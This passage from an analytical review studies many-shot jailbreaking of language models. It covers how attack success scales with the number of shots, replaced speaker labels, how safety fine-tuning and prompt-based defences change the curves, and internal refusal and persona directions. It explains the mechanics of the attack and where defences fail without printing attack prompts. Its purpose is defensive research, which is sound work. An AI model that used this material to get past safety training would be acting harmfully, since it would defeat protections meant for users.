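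The table compares the three kinds of growth. In each column the prior is one in a million and the odds are even at 138 shots. The middle column uses α = 0.5, and the last uses log(1 + N) so that the evidence starts at zero.

| Step | Slope, evidence growing as N | Slope, evidence growing as √N | Slope, evidence growing as log(1 + N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 to 128 shots | −2.5 | −2.2 | −1.5 |
| 128 to 256 | −17.4 | −7.2 | −2.3 |
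| 256 to 512 | −36.9 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| 512 to 1,024 | −73.9 | −15.9 | −2.8 |

Only the last column settles to a constant slope. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues would resemble the last column over a limited range if α were close to 1. Their correlations can't show how close the resemblance is, because they compare probabilities and so hardly test the low-NLL part of the curve. The fit errors of Arora and colleagues hardly test that part either.

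Plotting the log-odds of the trait-matching answer against the number of shots, N, would be a direct test. This is easy for yes-or-no questions, because the log-odds can be calculated from the probabilities of the two words. A straight line against N would support independent evidence, while one against log N would support the kind of discount that produces a power law. The test would need shot counts well past the crossover, where the three kinds of growth differ most.

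### Success rates on multimodal models

Zhang and colleagues use the undiscounted version, with the same average evidence for every harmful example, for models that accept both images and text. Examples of safe behaviour subtract evidence. The success rate need not equal the posterior, because either mode can produce a harmful reply:

success rate = p_s + (p_h − p_s)·P(harmful mode)

Here p_h and p_s are the chances of a harmful reply in the harmful and safe modes.

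They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 0, 4, 8 and 12 examples. Success rates rose at every step for every model, whether the attack used images, text or both. The rates were already between 11% and 42% with no examples, because the test inputs also contained adversarial alterations.

The logistic curve that Zhang and colleagues fitted to these rates also accounted for the strength of the alterations and the number of harm categories covered. Its typical error (root mean square) on held-out measurements was only 3.5 percentage points. But nearly all the reported success rates lie between 10% and 75%, where a logistic curve is close to a straight line, so this check hardly tests the flat ends that make the curve S-shaped.

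Their figures also give reason to doubt that each example adds the same amount of evidence. These are the results for image attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B, with success rates converted to log-odds.

| Examples | Success rate | Log-odds of success | Increase per added example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.3% | −1.03 | |
| 4 | 49.2% | −0.03 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 57.7% | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 65.0% | 0.62 | 0.08 |

The first four examples count for about three times as much as the later ones. The last column would be constant if each example contributed equally and the success rate tracked the posterior. In all 21 combinations of model and attack type, the largest step in log-odds is from zero to four examples.

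A discount like the one in Bigelow and colleagues' model would explain this, but so could a harmful mode that sometimes refuses. In that case, p_h is below 100%, and the success rate will level off while the evidence continues to grow at a steady rate. Twelve examples are too few to distinguish these explanations.

To allow for some overlap between examples, Zhang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the total evidence for every two examples that belong to similar categories of harm. This gives a plausible reason for later examples to count for less. But the number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of examples, so if every pair carried the same penalty, the penalties would eventually exceed the evidence and extra examples would start to make the model safer. The correction may be reasonable for a dozen examples, but it can't hold unchanged for hundreds.

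They also looked for the two modes inside Qwen3-VL-8B. They collected its activations while it responded to various prompts, reduced them to fewer dimensions, and fitted mixtures of one to four bell-shaped clusters. They compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, where a lower score is better. The score falls as the fit gets closer and rises as parameters are added.

| Clusters | Bayesian information criterion |
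|---|---|
| 1 | 100,988 |
| 2 | 96,813 |
| 3 | 100,323 |
| 4 | 104,936 |

Two clusters clearly fit best. This supports describing the model's behaviour with two modes, but we would also expect this result if refusals and compliant answers merely produce different activations, which they probably do under any theory. Stronger support would come from showing that the balance between the clusters shifts with each added example by the amount Bayes' rule predicts.

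### Whether in-context learning is Bayesian at all

A formula derived from Bayes' rule can fit a learning curve even if the model does not follow the rule. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests for a more basic property of Bayesian learners, called the martingale property. A learner with this property should not drift in its average prediction if it generates more examples itself and adds them to the prompt, because those examples contain no new information. A Bayesian learner should have the property when examples are independent draws from one source, since their order then carries no information and the learner should treat every ordering alike.

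Falck and colleagues gave Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models the results of 50 simulated coin flips and had each model continue the sequence many times. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception, but over 100 flips they left that range more often. Most models also failed when the data were random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a test that described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words. The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

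Failures on the longer continuations are less damaging than they look. Falck and colleagues point out that small errors compound when a model builds on its own output. With a 1% chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 63%. A many-shot jailbreak does not require such continuations, because the attacker supplies all the examples.

Their results on uncertainty are more relevant to the jailbreaking curves. A Bayesian learner's uncertainty about the coin's bias should shrink at a known rate as it sees more flips. For Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly, as if each flip counted for less than it should. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the Bayesian rate. So some models seem to discount evidence even on a simple task with no safety training to overcome.

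Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable conclusion from similar experiments. All the models they tested initially favoured heads. When the prompt stated the coin's bias, models without instruction tuning mostly ignored it and still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%. Including a sequence of flips in the prompt had much more influence. Three flips noticeably improved the predictions, although even 100 did not make them fully match the true bias. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the error to poor priors rather than faulty updating.

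Their updating rule also had to give older flips less weight. They tracked the models' predictions over 100 flips of a coin whose bias switched from 75% heads to 25% halfway through. Bayesian updating with equal weight on every flip did not match the predictions well. The match was much better, and in some cases nearly perfect, when the rule multiplied the accumulated counts by a factor slightly below 1 before adding each new flip. Giving older flips less weight is reasonable when a coin's bias can change, so this is not necessarily a departure from Bayesian reasoning.

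The two papers disagree partly because they apply different standards. Falck and colleagues test whether models satisfy conditions that every Bayesian learner must meet, while Gupta and colleagues test whether the predictions roughly follow a Bayesian path. A model could fail the first, stricter test and still change its behaviour at about the point a two-mode formula predicts.

However, the way old evidence fades matters a great deal for long prompts. Suppose each shot contributes 0.1 nat when it is new and loses 1% of its remaining weight with every later shot, while the prior stays fixed. The total evidence then never exceeds 0.1/0.01, or 10 nats, which is too little to overcome a prior of one in a million. Under the power-law discount of Bigelow and colleagues, the total grows without limit if α is below 1. A discounting rule that works for 100 coin flips may therefore be badly wrong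 for hundreds of shots.

Models also err in different directions. In *BayesBench* (2026), each model saw 100 coin flips, one per turn, and predicted the next. The predictions usually moved the right way, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved toward 0 or 100% well before the evidence justified it. A discount would correct the formula for the smaller models but make it worse for the larger ones. To apply a Bayesian formula to jailbreaking, researchers would therefore probably need to measure the evidence per shot separately for each model.

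## Whether safety training changes the starting point or the rate

Researchers can test the claim that in-context learning overrides safety training by training a model further and measuring its NLL curve again. If safety training only makes the harmful mode less probable before any examples, and the model still responds to each example as strongly as before, further training should raise the curve's intercept and leave the exponent unchanged. An attacker would need more shots but would still succeed with enough of them. If training instead changes how the model responds to the examples, the exponent should fall or the floor should rise. Published experiments provide some support for both possibilities.

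### What a lower prior would look like

The prediction is clearest in the version of the two-mode account that yields a power law, where the log-odds of the harmful mode after n examples are b + c·log n. Well past the crossover, lowering b multiplies the NLL by a constant and does not change the exponent c.

Before the crossover, the NLL is about −b − c·log n, so lowering b adds a constant to it. The NLL still falls by the same amount as n grows, but the fall looks smaller on log-log axes because the curve is higher. In the invented example below, c is 2, and training lowers b, the log-odds at one shot, from −6 to −12, which makes the harmful mode about 400 times less likely.

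| Shots | NLL before training | Slope from the row above | NLL after training | Slope from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.27 | | 9.23 | |
| 64 | 0.094 | −1.28 | 3.71 | −0.33 |
| 1,024 | 0.00038 | −1.98 | 0.14 | −1.17 |
| 16,384 | 0.0000015 | −2.00 | 0.0006 | −1.97 |

The examples have the same effect on the log-odds in both cases, and both curves eventually have a slope of −2. But someone who stopped at 64 shots would conclude that training had cut the exponent by about three-quarters. A flatter line over a short range is therefore weak evidence against the prior-shift hypothesis. A level or rising line would be much stronger evidence against it, because a lower prior alone never stops this curve from falling.

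### Ordinary safety training

Anil and colleagues followed the NLL curve through standard fine-tuning. They measured it on the insult test at several points during supervised training, and on the insult and deception tests during reinforcement learning. In each case the intercept rose and the exponent barely changed. They also saw no significant shift in the floor. (One figure caption has the intercept falling, but it also describes a lower chance of harmful replies at zero shots, which means a higher NLL.)

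The rise during reinforcement learning was too large for a change in the prior alone to explain. On the insult test, the plotted values run from about 100 to 160. If only the prior had changed, even a rise of 30 would require the chance of insulting the user to fall by a factor of about 10¹³.

Reinforcement learning may instead sharpen a model's predictions, as lowering the temperature would, and so make every unlikely token less likely, whether or not it is insulting. Halving the temperature roughly doubles the NLL of such a token. Multiplying every NLL by a constant would raise the intercept and preserve the exponent, which is the pattern Anil and colleagues observed. This would not require any change specific to insults.

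"Many-shot Jailbreaking" recomputes Claude 2.0's insult curve at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9 to test whether sharpening caused most of the curve's rise during training. If it had, some higher temperature should have reversed most of the rise. The best setting, 1.3, lowered the curve only slightly compared with that rise. Sharpening is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although the test does not cover other changes in how the model writes.

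### Training against the attack itself

General safety training contains few prompts that look like many-shot attacks, so Anil and colleagues next added some. For supervised training, they built prompts of 1 to 10 shots in which the example questions, example answers and final question could each be harmful or harmless. They trained the model to always give a harmless reply, then tested it on prompts of up to 30 shots.

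As training went on, up to about a billion tokens, the intercept for harmful answers rose and the exponent stayed about the same. For prompts full of harmless answers, the exponent went to zero after enough training, so extra examples of good behaviour no longer made a good answer more likely. The model had apparently learned to give such answers without any examples.

The reinforcement learning version started from a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. Many-shot prompts of up to 10 shots replaced the usual harmlessness prompts, and a preference model (a model trained to score replies) penalised harmful replies. As before, the intercept rose and the exponent did not fall. Varying the many-shot prompts' share of the training mix, up to half, made no qualitative difference.

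In this experiment, the NLL of the fixed harmless answers also rose during reinforcement learning, even though the training encouraged harmless behaviour. Anil and colleagues attribute this to a growing mismatch between the model's own writing and the texts in the test. The same drift probably affects the harmful texts, so part of the rise in their NLL, and therefore in the intercept, may be unrelated to refusing.

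The exponent is also uncertain, because all these tests used long answers, which give imprecise estimates of it. Anil and colleagues did not track the yes-or-no personality questions through training. They also report the retrained models' NLL but not how often those models complied. The unchanged slopes are good evidence that the examples still influence the retrained models, but weaker evidence that enough examples would still jailbreak them.

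### Small models with known tasks

Arora and colleagues ran a more controlled version in which they knew what the models had learned beforehand. They fine-tuned their small transformers, which had been pretrained equally on text from five random processes, to favour one process, with the other four standing in for unwanted behaviour. They then gave the models examples from each process and fitted the Bayesian law to the resulting curves.

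The law separates two possible effects of training. Training could lower the prior of an unwanted process, so that more examples are needed to bring it back. It could also lower the per-example probabilities, which Arora and colleagues treat as the model's knowledge of the process. This would limit how fully the process can return and reduce the evidence each example supplies.

The experiments compared two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model only on samples from the favoured process, in amounts from 1% to 100% of the pretraining data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the model to prefer a sample from the favoured process over a paired sample from another process.

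Light SFT changed the models' priors strongly but their knowledge of each process much less. Past some amount of training, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured process, and larger models needed more training to reach that point. Heavier SFT also damaged the models' knowledge of the unwanted processes. So the prior-shift hypothesis holds for light fine-tuning of these models, but not for fine-tuning in general.

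DPO changed the model's knowledge of every process, including the favoured one. This is a known side effect of the method, which rewards only the change in the good output's probability relative to the bad one's. For example, suppose the probability of a good output falls from 10% to 5% while that of a bad output falls from 10% to 0.1%. This counts as success under DPO because the good output is now 50 times as likely as the bad one, even though it is half as likely as before.

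The formulas also fit less well after fine-tuning, so the constants estimated from those fits are less reliable. The Bayesian law's typical error was 2.8% of the average value before fine-tuning, 7.0% after SFT and 8.5% after DPO. The other formulas' errors grew by similar amounts. Arora and colleagues say that DPO changed the shape of the curve, which a shift in the priors alone would not do under their law.

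### Base and Instruct versions of Llama

Arora and colleagues used the same method to compare a real model before and after its developer's fine-tuning. They fitted the Bayesian law to Llama 3.1 8B Base and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on their jailbreak set and three sets of personality questions. The Instruct model had lower priors for the unsafe answers, but with enough examples the posterior for those answers still rose until it levelled off near its maximum in both models. They conclude that instruction tuning changed the prior over tasks but not the model's knowledge of them, perhaps because developers use much less computation for it than for pretraining.

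The personality questions are stronger evidence than the jailbreak set, which every formula fitted badly. Instruct generally learned better from examples than Base did, except on the jailbreak set. That exception fits the conclusion poorly because it could mean that fine-tuning weakened learning from harmful examples specifically, though it could also reflect differences in style between the two models.

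The comparison isn't a controlled experiment either, since Meta's fine-tuning changed many things at once and included training against this attack. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta fine-tuned its models on safe replies that came after unsafe examples, and this effectively neutralised attacks of up to 256 shots with little or no increase in false refusals. The published safety results focus on the 405-billion-parameter model and an internal benchmark, and they include rates of unsafe replies but no slopes. Other groups later jailbroke the 8B Instruct model with far fewer than 256 shots. The training either worked less well on the smaller model or did not carry over to their prompts.

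### A result that goes the other way

In April 2025, Ackerman and Panickssery reported that a modest amount of fine-tuning could change the slope. They trained all layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one pass over about 4,000 examples. Some of the examples were many-shot prompts, with 8 to 65 shots for insults and 8 to 49 for harmful requests, and each ended with an appropriate reply. Half of these prompts used the model's standard labels for the user and assistant, and the other half used made-up labels to imitate an attacker whose standard labels the service had stripped out. The rest of the examples were ordinary conversations and number sequences for the model to continue.

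The tests used prompts of up to 48 shots, on new examples from the two sources used in training and on two other sets of harmful requests. The table gives the slope of the line fitted to the negative log-likelihood per token, with confidence intervals. A negative slope means extra shots make the harmful answer more likely.

| Test set | Original model, standard labels | Original model, replaced labels | Fine-tuned, standard labels | Fine-tuned, replaced labels |
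|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 (source used in training) | steeper than −0.022 | −0.022 ± 0.002 | −0.011 ± 0.002 | −0.013 ± 0.001 |
| Harmful requests 2 | steeper than −0.003 | −0.003 ± 0.001 | +0.010 ± 0.001 | +0.003 ± 0.001 |
| Harmful requests 3 | steeper than −0.007 | −0.007 ± 0.002 | +0.002 ± 0.001 | +0.001 ± 0.001 |
| Insults (source used in training) | −0.013 ± 0.001 | −0.013 ± 0.001 | +0.001 ± 0.001 | +0.005 ± 0.001 |

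Judging by the intercepts and final values, these slopes are the change in log NLL per doubling of the number of shots, so the exponents are somewhat larger than the slopes. A slope of −0.022 corresponds to an exponent of about 0.07 if the logarithm is base ten, or about 0.03 if it is natural.

Fine-tuning removed the downward slope on three of the four sets. On the first set of harmful requests, the slope was still clearly negative, even though the training data included that source. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start to work on the fine-tuned model for that set at around 256 shots. An attack of that length would need about four times the 8,192 tokens they treated as the model's limit. Meta built Llama 3.1 to accept 128,000 tokens, so someone could check this estimate on the same model.

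The model's replies improved along with the slopes. With standard labels and the longest prompts, two AI judges rated 54–56% of replies to the first set as appropriate before fine-tuning and 98% after. On the insult test, the share rated appropriate rose from 3–4% to 97–100%.

The fine-tuned model could still learn from harmless examples. In the parity task, each example pairs a row of 16 ones and zeros with the matching row of "odds" and "evens", and the prompt never states the rule. The fine-tuned model did almost exactly as well as the original with 1 to 64 examples. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, it scored 7.73 out of 10 and the original scored 7.85, a difference within the noise. Its style changed somewhat, and in long harmless conversations the judges more often preferred the original model's replies.

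### Why the slopes disagree

The most obvious difference is that Anil and colleagues trained on at most 10 shots and tested up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery tested no more shots than they had used in training. The slopes might therefore stay flat only up to the number of shots used in training. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge this possibility, but point out that the slopes in the original paper did not change as the attack grew to hundreds of shots. This is weak reassurance, because those slopes came from models without this kind of training.

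The range of shot counts in the training data can't be the whole explanation. If targeted training flattened the curve wherever it supplied examples, the curves reported by Anil and colleagues should have been flat up to 10 shots and then started to fall. They describe no such bend. A shortage of training is no better an explanation, because 4,000 prompts of up to 8,192 tokens total at most about 33 million tokens, a small fraction of the roughly one billion in the earlier experiment.

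Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to the made-up labels. They say that without examples that had such labels, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. This is plausible and would be easy to test by training two copies of one model on data that differs only in the labels.

The two experiments also differed in their starting points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already finished its safety training, and the judges rated 92–99% of its replies to prompts without examples as appropriate, which left little to gain at the start of the curve. The training prompts had at least 8 shots, so they targeted the range where the model still failed. With replaced labels, the fitted intercept hardly moved on three of the sets. It went from 0.18 to 0.21 on one, from 0.19 to 0.18 on another, and stayed at 0.37 on insults. This is close to the reverse of the earlier finding,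 in which the intercept moved and the slope did not.

Model size may also matter. Replacing the labels flattened the original Llama model's slopes on the harmful requests, but a similar change moved only the intercept for Claude 2.0. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that an 8-billion-parameter model has trouble working out what unfamiliar labels mean. A small model's slopes are also easier to flatten if they start out shallow, and Meta's own training against the attack may already have made Llama's shallower.

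Anil and colleagues sum the NLL over the whole answer, while Ackerman and Panickssery average it per token, but this probably doesn't explain why their results differ. If every answer is 100 tokens long, the total is 100 times the average at every number of shots, so the log-log slope is the same. When lengths vary, the total gives long answers more weight, which could change the slope somewhat but is unlikely to reverse its sign.

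The fitted formula probably matters more. Ackerman and Panickssery fit a straight line with no floor, so a higher floor or a lower prior would make the fitted slope shallower. That could explain part of the change on the first set of harmful requests, where the slope shrank and the intercept rose, but it can't explain the positive slopes.

### What a flat slope means

A flat slope could mean that the model no longer learns from harmful examples in its prompt, or that it still detects the pattern but has been trained to refuse in response. Retained performance on the parity task rules out a general loss of in-context learning, but it is consistent with both explanations.

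The positive slopes support the recognition explanation. If the model ignored the harmful examples, adding more would not change the NLL. Instead, extra examples made the harmful answer less likely on the second set of harmful requests and on the insults with replaced labels. In the two-mode account, this means the evidence from each shot had changed sign.

The training data would encourage this because every long run of bad behaviour in it ended with an appropriate reply, which made such a run a reliable sign of a good reply to come.

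A Bayesian model can represent such a rule by adding a third mode, in which the assistant misbehaves throughout the examples and then recovers when the real question arrives. The examples are equally likely whether the assistant will recover or keep misbehaving, so adding more of them cannot distinguish the two. If recovery starts with 99 times the weight of continued misbehavior, the chance of a harmful reply levels off at 1%, and the NLL of the decision to comply levels off at 4.6. If training adds this mode, changing only the priors can therefore remove the slope. Wolf and colleagues' theorem about long prompts would not apply, because it assumes that the prompt keeps supplying evidence for the bad component over the rest of the model.

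This argument depends on the model detecting when the real question has arrived. If it predicts a recovery at some unpredictable point, each further example of bad behaviour is evidence that no recovery is coming. A run much longer than any in training would then be strong evidence of that, and the slope would return. Made-up labels might help, because they let the model distinguish examples pasted in by a user from its own turn. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

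Slopes alone are also a poor guide to safety. With replaced labels, the original Llama model had a clear downward slope of −0.022 on the first set of harmful requests, yet the judges rated 99% of its replies after 48 shots as appropriate. A flat slope can mislead too. In a side experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery also trained the model to predict the bad answers inside the examples. This flattened the slopes very well, but they dropped the method because the model might be learning the bad behaviour. A model that already gives such answers a high probability has less to learn from the examples, so its curve would be flat without showing that the model resists them.

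A better test would use the yes-or-no personality questions, which neither group included in its training against the attack. Bigelow and colleagues have already measured Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these questions with up to 128 shots. Repeating the measurement on a fine-tuned copy would show whether fine-tuning changes the exponent when wording hardly matters and the number of shots goes well beyond 65.

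### Defences measured by success rate

More recent work on defences does not necessarily help settle the question, because a success rate at a single shot count does not show whether the intercept or the exponent changed. In May 2026, Chen and colleagues compared MTSA and MUSE, two methods that fine-tune a model against multi-turn attacks. With 32 shots, the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 63.5% to 28.0% with MTSA and 25.0% with MUSE. On Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 39.5% to 16.5% with MTSA and 14.5% with MUSE.

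As a rough illustration, suppose the negative logarithm of the success rate follows a power law with an exponent of 0.7 and no floor. An attack would then need about 140 shots to get back to a 63.5% success rate if MTSA raised only the intercept, and about 410 if it reduced only the exponent. Measurements at 32 shots fit both cases equally well.

Chen and colleagues varied the number of shots for their own defence, SafeEnd, which doesn't change the weights but adds one fixed example of a refusal to the prompt. From 32 to 256 shots, the success rate stayed at or below about 4% on all four models they tested. The NLL could be flat over that range, or it could be falling but still far too high for the model to comply. Kim and colleagues found that the NLL can drop steadily while the success rate stays near zero.

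On Llama with 32 shots, the attack succeeded 58.0% of the time when the refusal came at the start of the prompt, 42.5% when it came in the middle, and 4.2% when it came at the end. A learner that weighted every example equally, regardless of position, would not show this pattern. However, a refusal at the end comes after the real question, so it may work partly by changing which exchange the model is responding to.

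## Evidence from inside the models

Training experiments change a whole model at once, so they cannot show which parts produce the curve. To find those parts, researchers record a model's activations while it reads a prompt, or alter some of them and see whether the answer changes. Hardly anyone has done either for many-shot jailbreaking. The original paper contains one internal measurement, which concerns the labels that mark who is speaking.

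### How a model learns new labels

Many-shot prompts still work when the attacker replaces the usual "user" and "assistant" labels. To study how a model processes this change, Anil and colleagues swapped the labels for unrelated words, using "banana" and "orange" in some conversations and "bob" and "helen" in others. They tracked how the model represented these words as each conversation went on.

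The measurement uses the residual stream, a list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token and that every layer adds to. Anil and colleagues first recorded the residual stream at the standard labels in 1,000 conversations. They took the difference between the average activation at the assistant labels and the average at the user labels. The result is a vector d that points from "user" towards "assistant". For an activation a at one of the new labels, they computed the cosine similarity:

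cos(a, d) = a·d / (‖a‖·‖d‖)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A positive value means the model represents the word somewhat like the assistant label, and a negative value means it represents the word somewhat like the user label.

Anil and colleagues averaged the activations at layer 27 of 60 over 100 test conversations. Within the first few exchanges, the word standing for the assistant moved towards the assistant end of the scale and the word standing for the user moved towards the other end. The standard labels hardly moved. The researchers also removed the opening user message so that the assistant spoke first, which the model would rarely have seen in training. In an example they plot, the two words start the wrong way round and then switch.

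So the model infers from context which word marks which speaker. It would need to do this in any conversation with these labels, harmful or not. Anil and colleagues did not compare harmful with harmless examples here or check whether the similarity predicted compliance. They also did not alter the activations, so the measurement does not show that the model uses this direction.

Label learning also happens too early to explain the power law. The labels settle within a few exchanges, but the NLL of harmful answers keeps falling over dozens or hundreds of shots, so label learning could at most affect the start of the curve. Even there, it is an incomplete explanation. On the insult test, changing the format moved the whole curve up or down, and the curves stayed roughly parallel. If a few shots had made the new labels fully equivalent to the standard ones, the curves should have merged. This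 is only a hint that a label can look like "assistant" along one direction without triggering all of the behaviour that safety training attached to the real one, because the two experiments used different replacement labels.

### Heads and vectors for harmless tasks

Researchers know much more about how models learn harmless tasks from examples. But the answer depends on how they measure learning.

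Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing a model's prediction error at the 50th and 500th tokens of ordinary text. A large difference means the model benefits a lot from the extra context. Yin and Steinhardt also computed this difference, but they mainly measured accuracy on 19 tasks after ten examples. They disabled attention heads by replacing each head's output with its average, which removes the information specific to the prompt.

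Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on the ten-example tasks, while disabling induction heads had little effect on it. But disabling induction heads had the larger effect on the difference in prediction error, at least in models above 345 million parameters.

To get this result, Yin and Steinhardt had to separate induction heads from function-vector heads, two groups that overlap. In seven of their 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both roles, but heads that scored high on one usually scored fairly high on the other. When the researchers disabled induction heads without accounting for this overlap, accuracy fell noticeably. When they spared the top function-vector heads, accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell about as much as when they disabled random heads. Some earlier evidence for induction heads therefore probably came from heads that did both jobs.

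The distinction between prediction error and accuracy matters for many-shot jailbreaking because its curves mix the two. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a long harmful answer is a prediction error over hundreds of tokens, and much of its fall probably reflects wording and layout. The NLL of a yes-or-no answer is closer to accuracy on a short task. Both curves look like power laws. Induction heads could be responsible for much of the first and function-vector heads for most of the second, though nobody seems to have tested this.

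Results from a test that disables heads would need careful interpretation. Olsson and colleagues found that disabling most of the other heads in their models appeared to increase in-context learning. They explain that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or the context. If disabling a head impairs the model's use of general knowledge, the context can improve its predictions more, so measured in-context learning increases. Similarly, disabling a head might steepen a jailbreaking curve only because it made the harmful answer less likely at the start.

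The evidence for function vectors is causal. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* identified the attention heads that carry them by testing models on prompts with ten examples whose answers had been shuffled, so the examples no longer showed a task. The researchers set each head's output, one head at a time, to its average on intact prompts and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. They kept the ten most effective heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and the top 100 in Llama 2 70B. The function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs.

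Inserting that vector into a prompt with no examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only questions the model could answer with ten examples in the prompt. They show that a small number of heads can account for most of the accuracy a model gains from ten examples of a simple task.

Hendel and colleagues tested task vectors that contradict the prompt. The examples showed one task, such as giving the last item of a list, and the inserted vector came from another, such as giving the first item. The model performed the inserted task 77–95% of the time. It had apparently stopped relying on the examples once it had a summary of them. If compliance with harmful requests has a similar summary, replacing it should stop a many-shot prompt from working, even with every shot left in place. That would be a strong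 test, but nobody seems to have published an attempt.

Neither study explains how the summary forms, as Hendel and colleagues acknowledge. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples. This fits the toy model in which a head averages the examples, but a linear combination can weight them in any way, and the exponent depends on the weights.

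### From ten examples to thousands

The experiments on function and task vectors used about ten examples, roughly the number at which many-shot jailbreaking begins to work. Two later studies used more examples, but only on harmless tasks.

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, split the output u of an attention head into two parts:

u = w·u′ + b

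Here u′ is what the head would output if it could not attend to the examples, w is the share of its attention that goes to other tokens, and b is what it takes from the examples. The equation is exact for any prompt. The toy model of attention to the start token is a special case, with w = c/(n + c) after n shots.

Xiong and colleagues averaged w and b over a set of prompts, for every head and position, and applied the averages to prompts with no examples. With eight examples, this "task operator" reproduced much more of the learning than a task vector did. When the task was to reverse a sequence, Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.4% with the examples in its prompt, 51.6% with the operator and 6.3% with a task vector. A single vector seems to be enough for simple mappings, such as changing a word to capitals, but not when each part of the output depends on details of the input.

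Qwen3-4B scored zero on five lexical and algorithmic tasks when Xiong and colleagues applied only the operator's rescaling w or only its addition b at the fixed parts of the prompt. It scored between 8% and 100% when they applied both.

As the researchers added examples, the operator's accuracy rose and then fell on two of three algorithmic tasks. They attribute the fall to w approaching zero when there are many examples, which makes the operator noisy. This is the closest we have to an observation of the dilution that the toy model assumes. Plotting w against the number of examples for individual heads would test the assumption directly, because the toy model predicts the shape of that curve.

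They fixed the problem by dividing the examples into groups of eight, computing an operator for each group and averaging the operators. Accuracy then never fell as they added examples. On one task with 64 examples, it was higher than when the model read all 64 in one prompt. Since every group had eight examples, w stayed at its eight-example level, so dilution could not have contributed to any improvement in accuracy. The improvement must have come from averaging over more examples. This modestly supports the averaging model over the dilution model, but the evidence comes from three simple tasks and one language model, and accuracy figures can't test the exponent.

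Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, used up to about 2,000 examples, mostly to teach models of around 7 billion parameters to sort short texts into categories. They restricted which examples could attend to one another, rather than looking for particular heads, and let the final question attend to all of the examples.

In one experiment, each example could attend only to its own block of examples, two nearby blocks and the first block in the prompt. On a dataset of banking queries with 77 categories, blocks of 50 examples gave 95% of the accuracy of unrestricted attention. Blocks of fewer than ten gave almost none of it, however many blocks there were. Once the blocks were large enough, adding more of them raised accuracy sharply.

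Isolated examples were nearly useless, so examples need some nearby context. But the model can benefit from hundreds of examples without combining them all before it reaches the question. This partly supports the toy model's assumption that the network summarises each example separately, although the need for nearby context suggests that the summaries are not entirely separate.

Bertsch and colleagues conclude that extra examples help mainly because the model can retrieve ones that resemble the question. Choosing relevant examples raised accuracy on the banking queries by 51.5 percentage points with one example and by 4.9 with 1,500. The jailbreaking data show a small parallel. In the HarmBench replication, examples from the same category as the final question also helped mostly when there were few of them. If many-shot jailbreaking does work through retrieval, the theory that gives similar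 examples more weight would be more relevant than the one that counts all shots equally.

However, finding a close match among the examples helps much more with sorting queries into 77 categories than with deciding whether to comply. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) criticises the experiment for covering only classification and argues that the comparison between restricted and full attention may be biased because the restricted version can give access to more examples. Bertsch and colleagues themselves note that most research on the mechanism of in-context learning has used simple tasks with fewer than ten examples. They found that some properties change in longer prompts. For example, reordering 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as reordering ten.

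### Directions for persona and refusal

Safety researchers have mostly looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to a trait or to refusal. The steering experiments and the two clusters of activations described earlier are examples of this work.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, measured how examples of bad behaviour in a prompt change a model's activations. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who developed SafeEnd.) For each trait, such as malice or sycophancy, they computed a "persona vector", the difference between a model's average activations when it displayed the trait and when it did not. They then gave two open models prompts with 0 to 20 examples of the trait, and measured how far the activation at the last token before the reply lay along this vector. Prompts that moved the activation further along the vector tended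 to produce replies that showed more of the trait.

This is better evidence than the label experiment because it connects an internal quantity to the behaviour in question, but it covers few examples and few prompt lengths. Across only 20 examples, it is hard to tell whether the position rises by a fixed amount per shot or per doubling of the number of shots, and only the second would lead naturally to a power law. The researchers also caution that the measure is more reliable for obvious shifts in persona than for subtle ones.

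The refusal direction comes from the same kind of subtraction. As *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes the method, Arditi and colleagues (2024) recorded activations at the end of simple harmful instructions and simple harmless ones, then took the difference between the averages:

r = (average for harmful − average for harmless) / ‖average for harmful − average for harmless‖

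They found that this single direction summarises much of a model's refusal behaviour. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses the same method with 450 prompts of each kind.

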